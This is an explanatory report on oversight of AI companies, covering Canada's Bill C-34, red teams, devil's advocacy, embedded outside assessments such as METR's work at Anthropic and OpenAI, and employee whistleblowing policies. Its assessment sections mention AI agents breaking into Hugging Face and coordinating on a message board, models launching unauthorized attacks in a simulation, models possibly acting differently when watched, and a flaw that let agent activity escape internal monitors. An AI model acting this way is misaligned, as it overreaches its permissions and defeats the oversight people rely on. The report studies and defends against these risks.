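Canadian law did not require OpenAI to report the account, and as of early December 2026 it still would not. Ministers first relied on putting pressure on the company. Solomon complained in BetaKit's *Evan Solomon will meet Sam Altman as OpenAI faces pressure* that he had seen no detailed plan for carrying out its promises. According to CIPPIC, a Canadian technology law clinic, his talks with Altman reportedly covered having Canadian experts assess flagged conversations. That would take some decisions away from a company with a commercial interest in them, but it would also let more strangers read private, mostly harmless conversations.

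The federal government then introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, in June. Under the text published by the Parliament of Canada, a chatbot would have to interrupt any conversation in which a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, and direct the user to a crisis service staffed by humans. Companies would also have to publish the number of times they notify the police and their criteria, "if any", for doing so, which means a company could comply without having any criteria. The maximum penalty for breaking the rules would be C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, according to Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026).

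Publishing the number of notifications would help less than it seems. If a company reported 204, the public still could not tell how many were right or how many attackers the reviewers had missed. The bill would also need to cover how many accounts reviewers considered but did not report, and what the police found when they followed up. Still, publishing the criteria for notification would let outsiders argue about the threshold before an attack instead of afterwards. Geist (2026), a Canadian law professor, similarly argued that legislation should start with full disclosure of companies' safety policies and how they enforce them.

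The B.C. government (2026) wanted more, and called for clear reporting thresholds that would apply to every AI company in Canada. Niki Sharma, then the province's attorney general, later also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. In CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026), the federal justice minister's office replies that criminal law already applies to technology companies. The law professor Robert Diab agrees that the code needs no change, and says the legal duties in Bill C-34 would make such cases easier to argue in court. The province sued OpenAI in September, but Sharma's party then lost power. CityNews' *New report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats ‘deeply disturbing’* (2026) reports that she urged the incoming premier, Lorne Doerkson, to continue the lawsuit.

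Civil liberties advocates fear that the bill already goes too far. *Bill C-34's AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk*, by an official of the Justice Centre for Constitutional Freedoms, argues that vague duties and large fines will push companies to send harmless users' conversations to the police, who would normally need a judge's permission to obtain them. The essay overstates part of its case, because the clause on crisis services directs users to help without sending their conversations anywhere. The bill also sets no penalty for failing to call the police. But companies that have just seen OpenAI face dozens of lawsuits may well over-report anyway, and the disclosure rules would not penalise them for it.

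The bill could still change. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) reports that a parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, and that the government has the majority to decide which ones pass. GALA's *New digital safety regime raises the bar for social media platforms* notes that the regulator the bill would create could issue guidance on when to contact the police, which might become a national threshold in practice.

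European Union law already imposes a stronger duty. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content to tell the authorities promptly if they suspect a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The crime need only be likely, not imminent. It is unsettled, however, whether a private conversation with a chatbot counts as hosted content. In the United States, federal law lets communications providers disclose messages in an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury, but generally doesn't require them to. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 for failing to warn users that ChatGPT could be dangerous, and is criminally investigating the company over a shooting at Florida State University.

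### Suspected state hackers and weapons-seekers

Companies can share warnings about state-backed hackers with less risk to innocent people. In 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had shut down accounts used by five groups linked to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how a group that the company believed was backed by the Chinese state used Claude against about 30 organisations. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and investigated for ten days, during which it banned accounts, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It told the public in November.

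Hacking cases are easier partly because hackers leave technical traces, which other companies and governments can compare with their own records. A target can also protect itself without learning who the user was. If the warning is wrong, the target may have wasted a few days checking its systems, while a teenager wrongly reported as a future killer could suffer far more.

People who seek biological or chemical weapons are harder to identify, because students and vaccine researchers ask some of the same questions. OpenAI wrote in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) that it may notify the police in egregious cases. Real weapons-seekers are presumably even rarer than future school shooters. If there were one among 100,000 flagged accounts, reviewers with the same 80% and 2% rates would be right about once in 2,500 referrals. That is about 50 times worse than 1 in 51, but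 the average referral would save as many lives if the attack would have killed 400 people instead of eight and the police were as likely to stop it.

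## Red teams and outside assessors

Nobody automatically checks what a company concludes about its own models, whereas someone outside the company can check OpenAI's judgement when it reports a user to the police. Independent challenge means that people who don't need a conclusion to be right try to find fault with it. Independence comes in degrees. A tester employed by a developer may not care whether the product team meets its launch date, but still depends on the chief executive for a job.

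A red team is a group assigned to find faults in a system, plan or belief by attacking it. At AI companies the term usually means people who try to make a model misbehave. A devil's advocate argues against a belief, such as that a model is safe enough to release. Governments can also test models themselves. In an embedded assessment, outsiders get employee-like access to a developer's systems, staff and documents. The table shows the usual arrangements, though contracts vary.

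| Form | Who appoints it | Who reads its report first | Who can suppress the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team for a model | The developer | The developer's safety staff | The developer |
| Devil's advocate | The leader whose belief is in question, or that leader's superior | The same leader | The same leader |
| Government testing | Ministers, though the developer may have to agree to provide the model | Officials and the developer | The government, or the developer by refusing access |
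| Embedded assessment | The developer, by invitation | The developer | The developer, as far as the contract allows |

In every case, someone who may dislike the findings can stop them from being shared. This matters less when that person is also the decision-maker, who has at least read them, than when a product manager can withhold a red team's report from the chief executive.

### Testing the model

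Launch dates limit how long red teams can test a model. In April 2025 Cristina Criddle of the Financial Times reported, in "OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time", that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week to check its o3 model before the planned release. Someone who had tested the earlier GPT-4 said they had been given six months, and that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. OpenAI responded that automated tests had made its checks more efficient. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, also said it had tested o3 for a relatively short time and with simple tools.

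Suppose testers have the same chance of finding a particular fault each day, and take 60 days on average to find it. They would find it within a week about 11% of the time, and within six months about 95% of the time. Automation could make up for much of the time lost in a short test, but it is better at repeating known checks than at noticing a new kind of fault. A decision-maker who reads that a red team found nothing should ask how long the team looked.

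Government testers don't work for the developer, so it can't fire them over an unwelcome result. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and has also measured how often OpenAI's models launched unauthorized attacks in a simulation. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

These figures come from a simulation, so they don't mean that GPT-6 Astra would attack something in 29.2% of ordinary tasks. The difference between the models is more informative than either figure, though part of it may reflect skill, since a weaker model might not find a way to attack. A model that recognises the simulation might also attack more freely because nobody can get hurt, or behave better because somebody is watching, and it is hard to know which.

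Government testing has a weakness too, because British law doesn't generally require developers to hand over a model before release. A company that disliked the institute's figures could stop cooperating, but doing so would embarrass the company, which gives the institute some leverage.

### Assigned and sincere dissent

The people interpreting a test result may all want the same conclusion, and the traditional remedy is to appoint a devil's advocate. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis, "Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making", pooled laboratory experiments that compared people who had only an expert's recommendation with people who also had a critique of it. Some studies tested another method, dialectical inquiry, in which people receive a rival plan built on opposite assumptions. Devil's advocacy led to better decisions than the recommendation alone, while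 the results for dialectical inquiry were less conclusive.

Schwenk's result is encouraging because a critique takes little effort and the critic needn't have a better plan. But an executive has to keep working with the critic afterward, which participants in a laboratory experiment don't. In an experiment by David Schweiger, William Sandberg and James Ragan (1986), groups that used either method made better recommendations than groups that aimed for consensus. Members of the consensus groups were happier with their group and more willing to accept its decision, which may explain why companies don't use devil's advocates more often.

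Role-played dissent seems to work less well than sincere dissent. In "Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent" (2001), Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers compared groups in which one member sincerely disagreed with the majority and groups in which the experimenters assigned a member to argue the minority view. Groups with an assigned advocate either didn't know the advocate's real opinion, knew that it matched the role, or knew that it didn't. Groups with a sincere dissenter produced more and better solutions than groups with any of the three kinds of advocate.

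In one version of the experiment, the advocate really held the assigned view but still did less well than the sincere dissenter, which suggests that insincerity isn't the only problem. Perhaps the assignment itself weakens dissent, because the others can treat the dissent as part of the procedure and wait for it to finish. Another paper by Nemeth and colleagues that year found that a devil's advocate prompted people to think of more arguments for the view they already held.

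Schwenk's and Nemeth's results are compatible, because Schwenk compared assigned criticism with no criticism and Nemeth compared it with sincere disagreement. A company where nobody objects to a launch should probably appoint a devil's advocate. But if a tester already objects, the company would do better to bring that tester to the meeting than to assign a colleague to argue against the launch.

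Suppose 10 of every 100 safety assessments are seriously wrong. A devil's advocate who has to object to all of them is right 10% of the time, so the fact that they objected gives the reader no information. A critic who is free to agree might object to 7 of the 10 wrong assessments and 14 of the 90 sound ones, so one in three of that critic's objections would be right. An executive can ignore the fact that an assigned objection was made but still has to read the arguments, and busy people may find that habit difficult to keep up.

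### Israel's review unit

The best-known permanent devil's advocate is a review unit in Israeli military intelligence. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel by surprise. Israel's intelligence chiefs had clung to the belief that Egypt wasn't ready for war. Military intelligence created the unit after an official inquiry, the Agranat Commission. Israelis often call the unit *ipcha mistabra*, Aramaic for roughly "the opposite is more likely".

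Yosef Kuperwasser, who had led the research division of military intelligence, described the unit in *Lessons from Israel's Intelligence Reforms* (2007). Its officers were experienced and respected by the analysts. They criticised the division's papers and wrote others that argued against its conclusions. They also examined dangerous changes that nobody expected. The analysts they criticised couldn't block their memos, which went straight to the head of military intelligence and all the major decision-makers. On paper, this is a better arrangement than most testers at AI companies have.

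Israeli military intelligence's review unit did not prevent the surprise of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked from Gaza and killed about 1,200 people. According to Israeli press reports after the attack, the head of the unit had warned more than once in the preceding weeks against the prevailing view that Hamas was deterred and didn't want a war. That view persisted, and the army did not prepare for an invasion. The full memos are not public, so it is hard to know whether they warned of an attack on that scale or of a more general escalation.

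The unit's duty to disagree may have made its warnings easy to dismiss, but a warning from an analyst with no such duty was dismissed too. Ronen Bergman and Adam Goldman reported in The New York Times in November 2023 that an analyst in Unit 8200, the signals intelligence service, had warned that July about a Hamas exercise that resembled an attack plan Israel had obtained more than a year earlier. A colonel praised the analyst's work but dismissed the scenario as imaginary. The belief that Hamas was deterred therefore seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the unit's duty to disagree.

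One disaster can't show how often anyone heeds the unit. That would require knowing how many objections it has raised since 1973, how many were right, and how many changed a decision, and these figures aren't public. Any mistakes the unit prevented would be hard to identify. The case does show that a direct channel to every decision-maker isn't enough, because the people who receive the unit's memos don't have to act on them.

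### Outsiders inside the developer

Outside testers of AI models mostly work through a remote connection to a single model. They can see what the model does, but not whether the developer would notice the same behavior inside the company. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to defeat some of the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) counts this as the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer's internal systems.

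The METR employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic didn't know about. One could cause the company to misclassify some of its agents' activity, making its monitors much less likely to examine that activity. METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Remote testers would almost certainly have missed it, because the fault was in the company's systems, not in the model.

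METR returned to this kind of work in the summer, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit that studies AI risk, went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they planned to stay two days but worked there for six, over three visits. After they questioned how OpenAI had put its data together and pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back to see more.

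OpenAI chose the dates in scope, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records that the outside investigators read were from 7 July or later. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, lists other matters that the agreement left out, including how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and planned repairs. The outside investigators could therefore describe what the agents had done, but could not judge whether OpenAI's staff should have stopped them. They also didn't see OpenAI's report before publication and couldn't vouch for it.

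OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 records of agents' work, including the agents' written reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. To read all the records in the six days they had, each investigator would have had to finish about 72 very long documents a day. They delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Until the third visit, they thought a common term in the messages referred to a project phase, when it was an agent's name. Charnock and colleagues add that they couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data.

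Even so, the visit gave the public an account of the agents' behaviour that OpenAI hadn't written. It also seems to have led to more access. In October, according to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour by its agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. At both companies, one or two outsiders needed only three weeks to find faults that the staff had missed. People who build a system tend to test it against the failures they had in mind when they built it, so missing these faults isn't necessarily a sign of incompetence.

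### The assessment of research acceleration

METR's most consequential assessment of 2026 concerned the risk that AI will speed up AI research and bring dangerous capabilities sooner than anyone has planned for. No single model test could measure this risk. Anthropic publishes reports on it, and METR (2026) had already written in May that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, and METR thought the sample was too small, the questions too coarse and the framing poor.

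METR spent about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, studying Anthropic's data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's account of its access. The investigators saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and efficiency, staff surveys, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own. They interviewed about 15 important staff members and met frequently with two researchers who specialised in measuring the speed-up. Anthropic kept some particularly sensitive topics out of the interviews and withheld a small amount of relevant data.

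METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's main index of test scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR attributed most of the current speed-up to AI, but with less confidence, because other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025.

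METR also compared the public and private versions of the risk report that Anthropic wrote in August. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic called the speed-up from AI significant in the public version but put it below a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the main indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

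Anthropic's public sentence was arguably true, since its central estimate of 1.97 was below 2 and the company thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low. But a reader would hardly guess from the sentence that the best estimate was so close to 2. The same kind of softening happens when a director summarises a tester's findings for an executive, but here the company was summarising its own findings for the public. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

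The difference mattered because Anthropic's safety policy attaches consequences to this kind of speed-up. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning. Five days later, Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for accelerated progress. Anthropic had also been preparing its own analysis, so the timing alone doesn't show that METR's review prompted the announcement.

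### Control over access and redaction

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, but the public received much less. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could freely publish its main conclusions and tell readers where those conclusions depended on the removed evidence. It conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than is ideal for questions this important.

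Outside assessors may not be fully independent. A company that decides what they may see and publish can shape their findings without lying, and assessors who want to be invited back have a reason to soften their criticism. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that researchers and evaluators had worried about this kind of influence. The terms of METR's work varied a good deal in 2026.

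| Work | What the developer could do to the report | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation at OpenAI, August | Remove any non-public information | Limited quotations from the agents' raw reasoning to 30 and cut some figures |
| Review of Anthropic's report on misalignment, October | Veto publication or remove anything | Removed nothing |
| Assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, November | Remove any non-public information | Removed most of the most informative evidence |
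| METR's embedded team at Anthropic, from October | Remove only a few kinds of information | Work under way |

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was the review over which Anthropic had the most power, yet Anthropic made no cuts to it. The review rested on a single internal document, so it probably contained few secrets worth cutting. Anthropic removed much more from the November assessment, which had much deeper access. Deeper access tends to produce better conclusions but leave the public with less of the evidence for them, so a long list of redactions can be a sign that the assessors saw something important.

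In its report on OpenAI, METR wrote that it knew a harsh account could discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. It admitted that this had affected its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redaction, but it stood by its substantive claims. OpenAI's feedback led METR to correct errors and to change some emphasis and tone. The admission makes METR more credible, but readers still can't tell what it would have written about OpenAI in a bolder draft.

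Money seems to be a smaller problem. METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models for the August investigation, which it valued at roughly $400,000. That was less than 1% of the roughly $71 million in commitments it had raised over the previous six months. Control over access gives OpenAI much more influence, because METR can find other donors but has no other source of that access.

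METR's record is the best evidence in its favour. An assessor afraid of losing access would hardly have written in May that Anthropic's report failed to support its conclusion, or in November, weeks before the company's planned stock-market listing, that the public had received an understatement. But the public sees only what METR published and can't tell how many findings METR dropped or toned down. METR once wrote, in *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, that it had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight.

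Anthropic has a serious reason for the redactions. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of its safety work. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a "roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the risk METR was worried about. He also acknowledged that the information was commercially sensitive. Both reasons support the same redactions, so outsiders can't tell how much each one influenced the decision.

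A second reader of METR's full report could settle part of the question without revealing anything to rivals. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress subpoena the report. METR (2026) did something similar in March, when it read an unredacted Anthropic report about sabotage by a model and assessed whether Anthropic's stated reasons for its redactions were sound. But METR can't credibly review its own report this way, since part of the question is whether its conclusions follow from the evidence.

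Ajeya Cotra (2026) makes the strongest case for publishing more, in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. She works at METR and took part in the OpenAI investigation, but wrote in a personal capacity. She argues that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for an assessor to just certify a company as safe. She wants assessors to publish their evidence and methods instead, so that other scientists can judge the quality of their work. Otherwise, a company could choose a friendly assessor without anyone noticing. Cotra thought the OpenAI report came fairly close to this standard, even though it left out the instructions METR gave its AI agents. METR's November report, six weeks after her essay, fell well short of it by METR's own account.

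In *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), Anthropic announced that a METR team would have employee-like access and would publish its own results. Six METR employees received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. They don't need Anthropic's approval to publish, and the company can cut only a few kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture.

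UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic has three tiers of outside evaluator, and those on the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, still need its permission to publish. The November assessment began before the new arrangement and was separate from it, so its heavy redactions don't show that Anthropic broke its promise. But they do show that the promise needs watching, because a broad reading of "model architecture" could probably cover the causes of the speed-up.

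### Seven questions for an embedded assessment

Charnock and colleagues wrote their paper in September 2026, when the leading companies had promised embedded assessments but hardly anyone had worked out the details. They compare practice in banking, nuclear power and other industries, where inspectors have long worked on site. They then list seven questions that a developer and an assessor should settle before the work begins.

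| Question | Main options | What Charnock and colleagues recommend |
|---|---|---|
| What can assessors examine? | Monitoring of internal agents, limits on what agents can do, the models' alignment | All three at least |
| How do they gather information? | Systems, staff, documents | All three, with the same access as employees who do similar work |
| How long do they stay? | A fixed period, a flexible one, or continuously | Continuously |
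| When do they come? | When the developer likes, at intervals, after an event, or unannounced | Extra investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| What terms apply? | Access, security, independence, legal protection | Agreement on all of these in advance |
| What do they publish? | Nothing, a notice that the review took place, a summary, or a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
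| To whom do they take serious concerns? | Nobody, a senior employee, the board, or a government body | A senior employee, then the board, and eventually government |

The first five answers determine whether the assessors find anything, and the other two determine what happens to their findings. On disclosure, Charnock and colleagues want the developer to see a draft and have a narrow right to remove sensitive information. The assessor should keep editorial control and tell readers whether any cut affects the conclusions. The developer should then publish a plan that says which recommendations it will adopt, and report on its progress.

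METR's November assessment met some of these conditions, because METR kept control of its conclusions and was open about how important the cuts were. But Anthropic's right to redact was not narrow. A narrower right might not have changed the result, since Charnock and colleagues also accept that companies have trade secrets to protect. It is hard to settle who should judge whether a fact is a trade secret or merely embarrassing, and in 2026 the company was usually the judge.

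The paper also mentions exit clauses, which would let a developer withdraw before the assessors publish. These might persuade a nervous company to take part, but developers would be most likely to withdraw when the findings were bad, so the published reports would make the industry look safer than it was. If a developer did withdraw, outsiders should at least be told.

Companies have some reason to be nervous about outside assessments, because an assessor's notes may become evidence in a lawsuit. Charnock and colleagues cite an American court that ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. While assessments remain voluntary, a developer that invites scrutiny takes on legal and reputational risks that its more secretive rivals avoid. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers largely have to accept these risks, because an assessment that couldn't turn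 up anything embarrassing wouldn't reassure anyone.

Escalation matters most when a finding can't wait for the next report. If assessors publish every three months, a problem found on a random day goes unreported for about six weeks on average, not counting the developer's review of the draft. OpenAI's responders identified the agents' message board on 27 June, and the attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. An embedded assessor who learned of the message board that day would have needed someone to contact immediately.

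Charnock and colleagues would make a senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response. They would send serious or unresolved concerns to the board or another oversight body, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee or Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Of the two, only OpenAI's committee can halt a release, so at Anthropic the board's own safety and risk committee would be a better choice.

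They also think that, as assessments mature, the most serious concerns should go to a government body if everyone inside the company has failed to deal with them. Developers and assessors would have to agree on this beforehand. Otherwise, an assessor who went to the authorities might break a confidentiality agreement, and the developer would probably not invite that assessor back.

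## Reporting lines for employees and protection for using them

Employees see a developer's models every day, while outside assessors work there for a few weeks or months. But an employee with bad news depends on the company for a salary, and often for shares worth far more. With a reporting line, that employee knows whom to approach. Under a dissent procedure, someone must consider the objection and answer it. Protection prohibits retaliation, in which the employer punishes the employee for speaking up. A report that the law protects from retaliation is called a protected disclosure.

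A reporting line, a dissent procedure and protection for employees who complain can each exist without the others. A company that runs a hotline but never replies has a reporting line but no dissent procedure. Even if the law stops a company from sacking employees who complain, it may still ignore their complaints.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate hearing that anyone who refused would lose all their shares, and that those who signed could not tell anyone about the agreement. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* quotes his testimony. Another researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, refused to sign. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a nonprofit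 that supports insiders, this put about $2 million of his shares at risk, or 85% of his family's net worth.

After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI dropped the clauses and released former employees from them, except where both sides had promised not to criticise each other. In June 2024, Saunders, Kokotajlo and 11 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked AI companies for four commitments in an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence".

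| Request in the letter | Position at OpenAI in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| No agreements that forbid criticism about risks | Mostly met, though mutual agreements remain |
| An anonymous route to the board, regulators and an independent body | Partly met, with a hotline that leads to the company's compliance team |
| A culture of open criticism, with trade secrets protected | Hard for outsiders to judge |
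| No retaliation against people who go public after other routes fail | Not promised in the United States, and promised in the EU only as far as the law requires |

The next month, whistleblowers complained about OpenAI to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* describes their concern that the company's confidentiality agreements appeared to require staff to ask permission before talking to regulators. OpenAI said it had never tried to bar such disclosures, and in October 2024 it became the first leading AI company to publish its whistleblowing policy.

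### OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy

The first version of OpenAI's reporting policy was three pages long. The January 2026 version has 13 and covers employees, interns, contractors and anyone else who works for the company (OpenAI, 2026). They can report misconduct, such as fraud or harassment, or an "AI safety concern", such as a model that behaves dangerously or a safeguard that seems too weak. They only need to reasonably believe that something may be wrong. A telephone and web service called the Integrity Line accepts anonymous reports and lets the company reply without learning who sent them.

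OpenAI's policy treats misconduct reports and safety concerns differently. Someone who reports misconduct should hear back within two business days and get an update within 30 days. OpenAI may also check for retaliation 30 to 45 days after closing some types of cases. The policy gives no deadlines for safety concerns. The compliance team reviews them with experts and asks whether the right people are making the decision, or have made it, with enough information. It can pass the matter to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee, or close it if it concludes that the right people have already decided.

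OpenAI therefore has a reporting line for safety concerns but only half of a dissent procedure, because someone must review the objection and nobody has to answer the argument. The company reasons that these disputes depend heavily on context, that colleagues are best placed to settle them in their ordinary work, and that people can disagree in good faith. This reasoning is fair but incomplete, because an employee who has already lost the argument in ordinary work may learn only that the review is over.

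The boundary between the categories is also odd because it depends on intent. Failing to follow the *Preparedness Framework* is a safety concern, while intentionally breaking OpenAI's safety policies is misconduct. A tester who finds that a team skipped a required evaluation is unlikely to know whether the team did so intentionally. It would help to mention both possibilities in the report, since the misconduct category comes with deadlines.

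AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's new policy the most comprehensive that any leading AI company has published. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the earlier version and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight. It welcomed the policy's deadlines but did not note that OpenAI lists them only under misconduct. It pointed out that the policy gives an employee who disagrees with the outcome no appeal and no direct route to the board's committee. AIWI also warns that courts may not enforce a company's promise not to retaliate, because most American employment contracts let the employer dismiss people at will.

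### What the other companies publish

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published companies' own answers about their whistleblowing rules in *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025). The table combines answers from Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic with what the companies have published.

| Company | Published rules | What staff can report | Who receives it | Anonymous reports | Deadline for a reply |
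|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full policy | Misconduct and safety concerns | Managers, compliance, HR, legal | Yes | For misconduct only |
| Anthropic | Policy on breaches of its safety framework | Breaches of the framework, with other matters under private policies | The Responsible Scaling Officer | Yes | No answer in the survey |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct, with other policies private | Breaches of law or its safety framework, and wider safety concerns | Board, ethics officer, legal, HR, an outside party | Yes | 7 days to acknowledge, 90 for an outcome |
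| Microsoft | General conduct rules and a safety framework | Concerns about the framework and AI governance | General company channels | Yes | None in the framework |
| Meta | General code of conduct | Breaches of law or the code | General company channels | Yes | None specific to AI |
| xAI | Safety framework only | Breaches of law | Managers, HR, legal | Yes, with no stated technical safeguards | None |

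Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that it covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's safety framework. Reports go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, then the co-founder Jared Kaplan, or to Anthropic's president if they concern that officer. Unlike a compliance clerk, a co-founder can act on a warning, but may also have approved the decision it criticises. Anthropic was the first of these companies to commit publicly to monitoring how well its reporting system works. According to Anthropic's *Voluntary Commitments*, staff also have an emergency alert system for harmful uses of its models and a forum for general safety suggestions.

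Google DeepMind described the strongest dissent procedure in the survey. If the company misses a deadline, an employee who has raised a concern may take it to the company's leaders and to regulators. But the detailed policies are private, so outsiders can't check the survey answer against them. Transformer asked Meta and Google's owner, Alphabet, whether they would publish AI whistleblowing policies, and neither responded.

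In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) lists "employee escalation" among the ways it learns of incidents, but does not promise to reply or to refrain from retaliation. In the survey, xAI also said that its policy named no specific forms of prohibited retaliation. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) does promise protection from retaliation.

Survey answers need careful reading. For example, OpenAI said it fully protected disclosures to outside parties, which the questionnaire defined to include journalists, but its note mentioned only government agencies. The company still forbids employees to reveal trade secrets publicly and treats leaks to the media as misconduct under its policy.

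### Procedures that oblige someone to answer

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors, has a Differing Professional Opinions programme for staff who disagree with one of its established positions. The employee submits a written objection. If it qualifies, a senior manager appoints a panel of three, and the employee can propose candidates for one seat. The panel examines the technical argument and writes a report. The manager then issues a written decision, which the employee can appeal to the head of the commission's staff. The commission aims to reach a decision in about four months.

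Michael Peck, a former inspector at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California, used the programme in 2013. He argued that the plant should shut down until its owner proved that the equipment could survive shaking from nearby faults. The panel disagreed, and the commission rejected his appeal in September 2014. He waited more than a year for the final answer, but people who had not made the original decision had to study his argument and explain in writing why they rejected it.

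American diplomats have had a similar arrangement since 1971. A State Department employee who disagrees with a policy can write to the Secretary of State's planning staff through the Dissent Channel. The staff should acknowledge the message within two working days, circulate it to the department's leaders, and normally send a substantive reply within 30 to 60 working days. The department's rules forbid retaliation.

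In July 2021, 23 employees at the embassy in Kabul used the channel to warn that the Afghan government could collapse soon after American troops left, and to urge a faster evacuation. Secretary of State Antony Blinken read the message, and the planning staff replied. Kabul fell on 15 August, and the evacuation was chaotic. The message may have sped up some preparations, but the employees sent it only a month before the city fell, which is less time than the channel normally allows for a reply.

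The protection has sometimes been weak. In April 1971, Archer Blood, the consul general in Dacca, forwarded his staff's protest against American silence over killings by Pakistan's army. President Nixon's administration then removed him from his post. In January 2017, about 1,000 diplomats signed a dissent against President Trump's ban on travellers from several mainly Muslim countries. The White House press secretary said they should either "get with the program" or go.

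An AI company could copy the nuclear panel with fairly little staff time. If staff raised 20 serious objections a year and each occupied three people for two weeks, the panels would take 120 working weeks, or under three full-time jobs. Speed would be a bigger problem, because a company that releases a model every few weeks can't wait four months. To make the process workable, the company might give the panel ten days and hold the release until the panel reports. A company would resist this because any employee could delay a launch, so it would need a quick way to screen out weak objections. The person doing the screening shouldn't be in charge of the launch.

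### California's protections

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It mostly imposes duties on companies but also gives their employees new rights. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, the act protects two overlapping groups.

Any employee can report a breach of the law itself, such as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or a failure by a large developer to follow its own safety framework. "Covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, can also report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. The danger must come from a catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. A covered employee may tell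 the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem.

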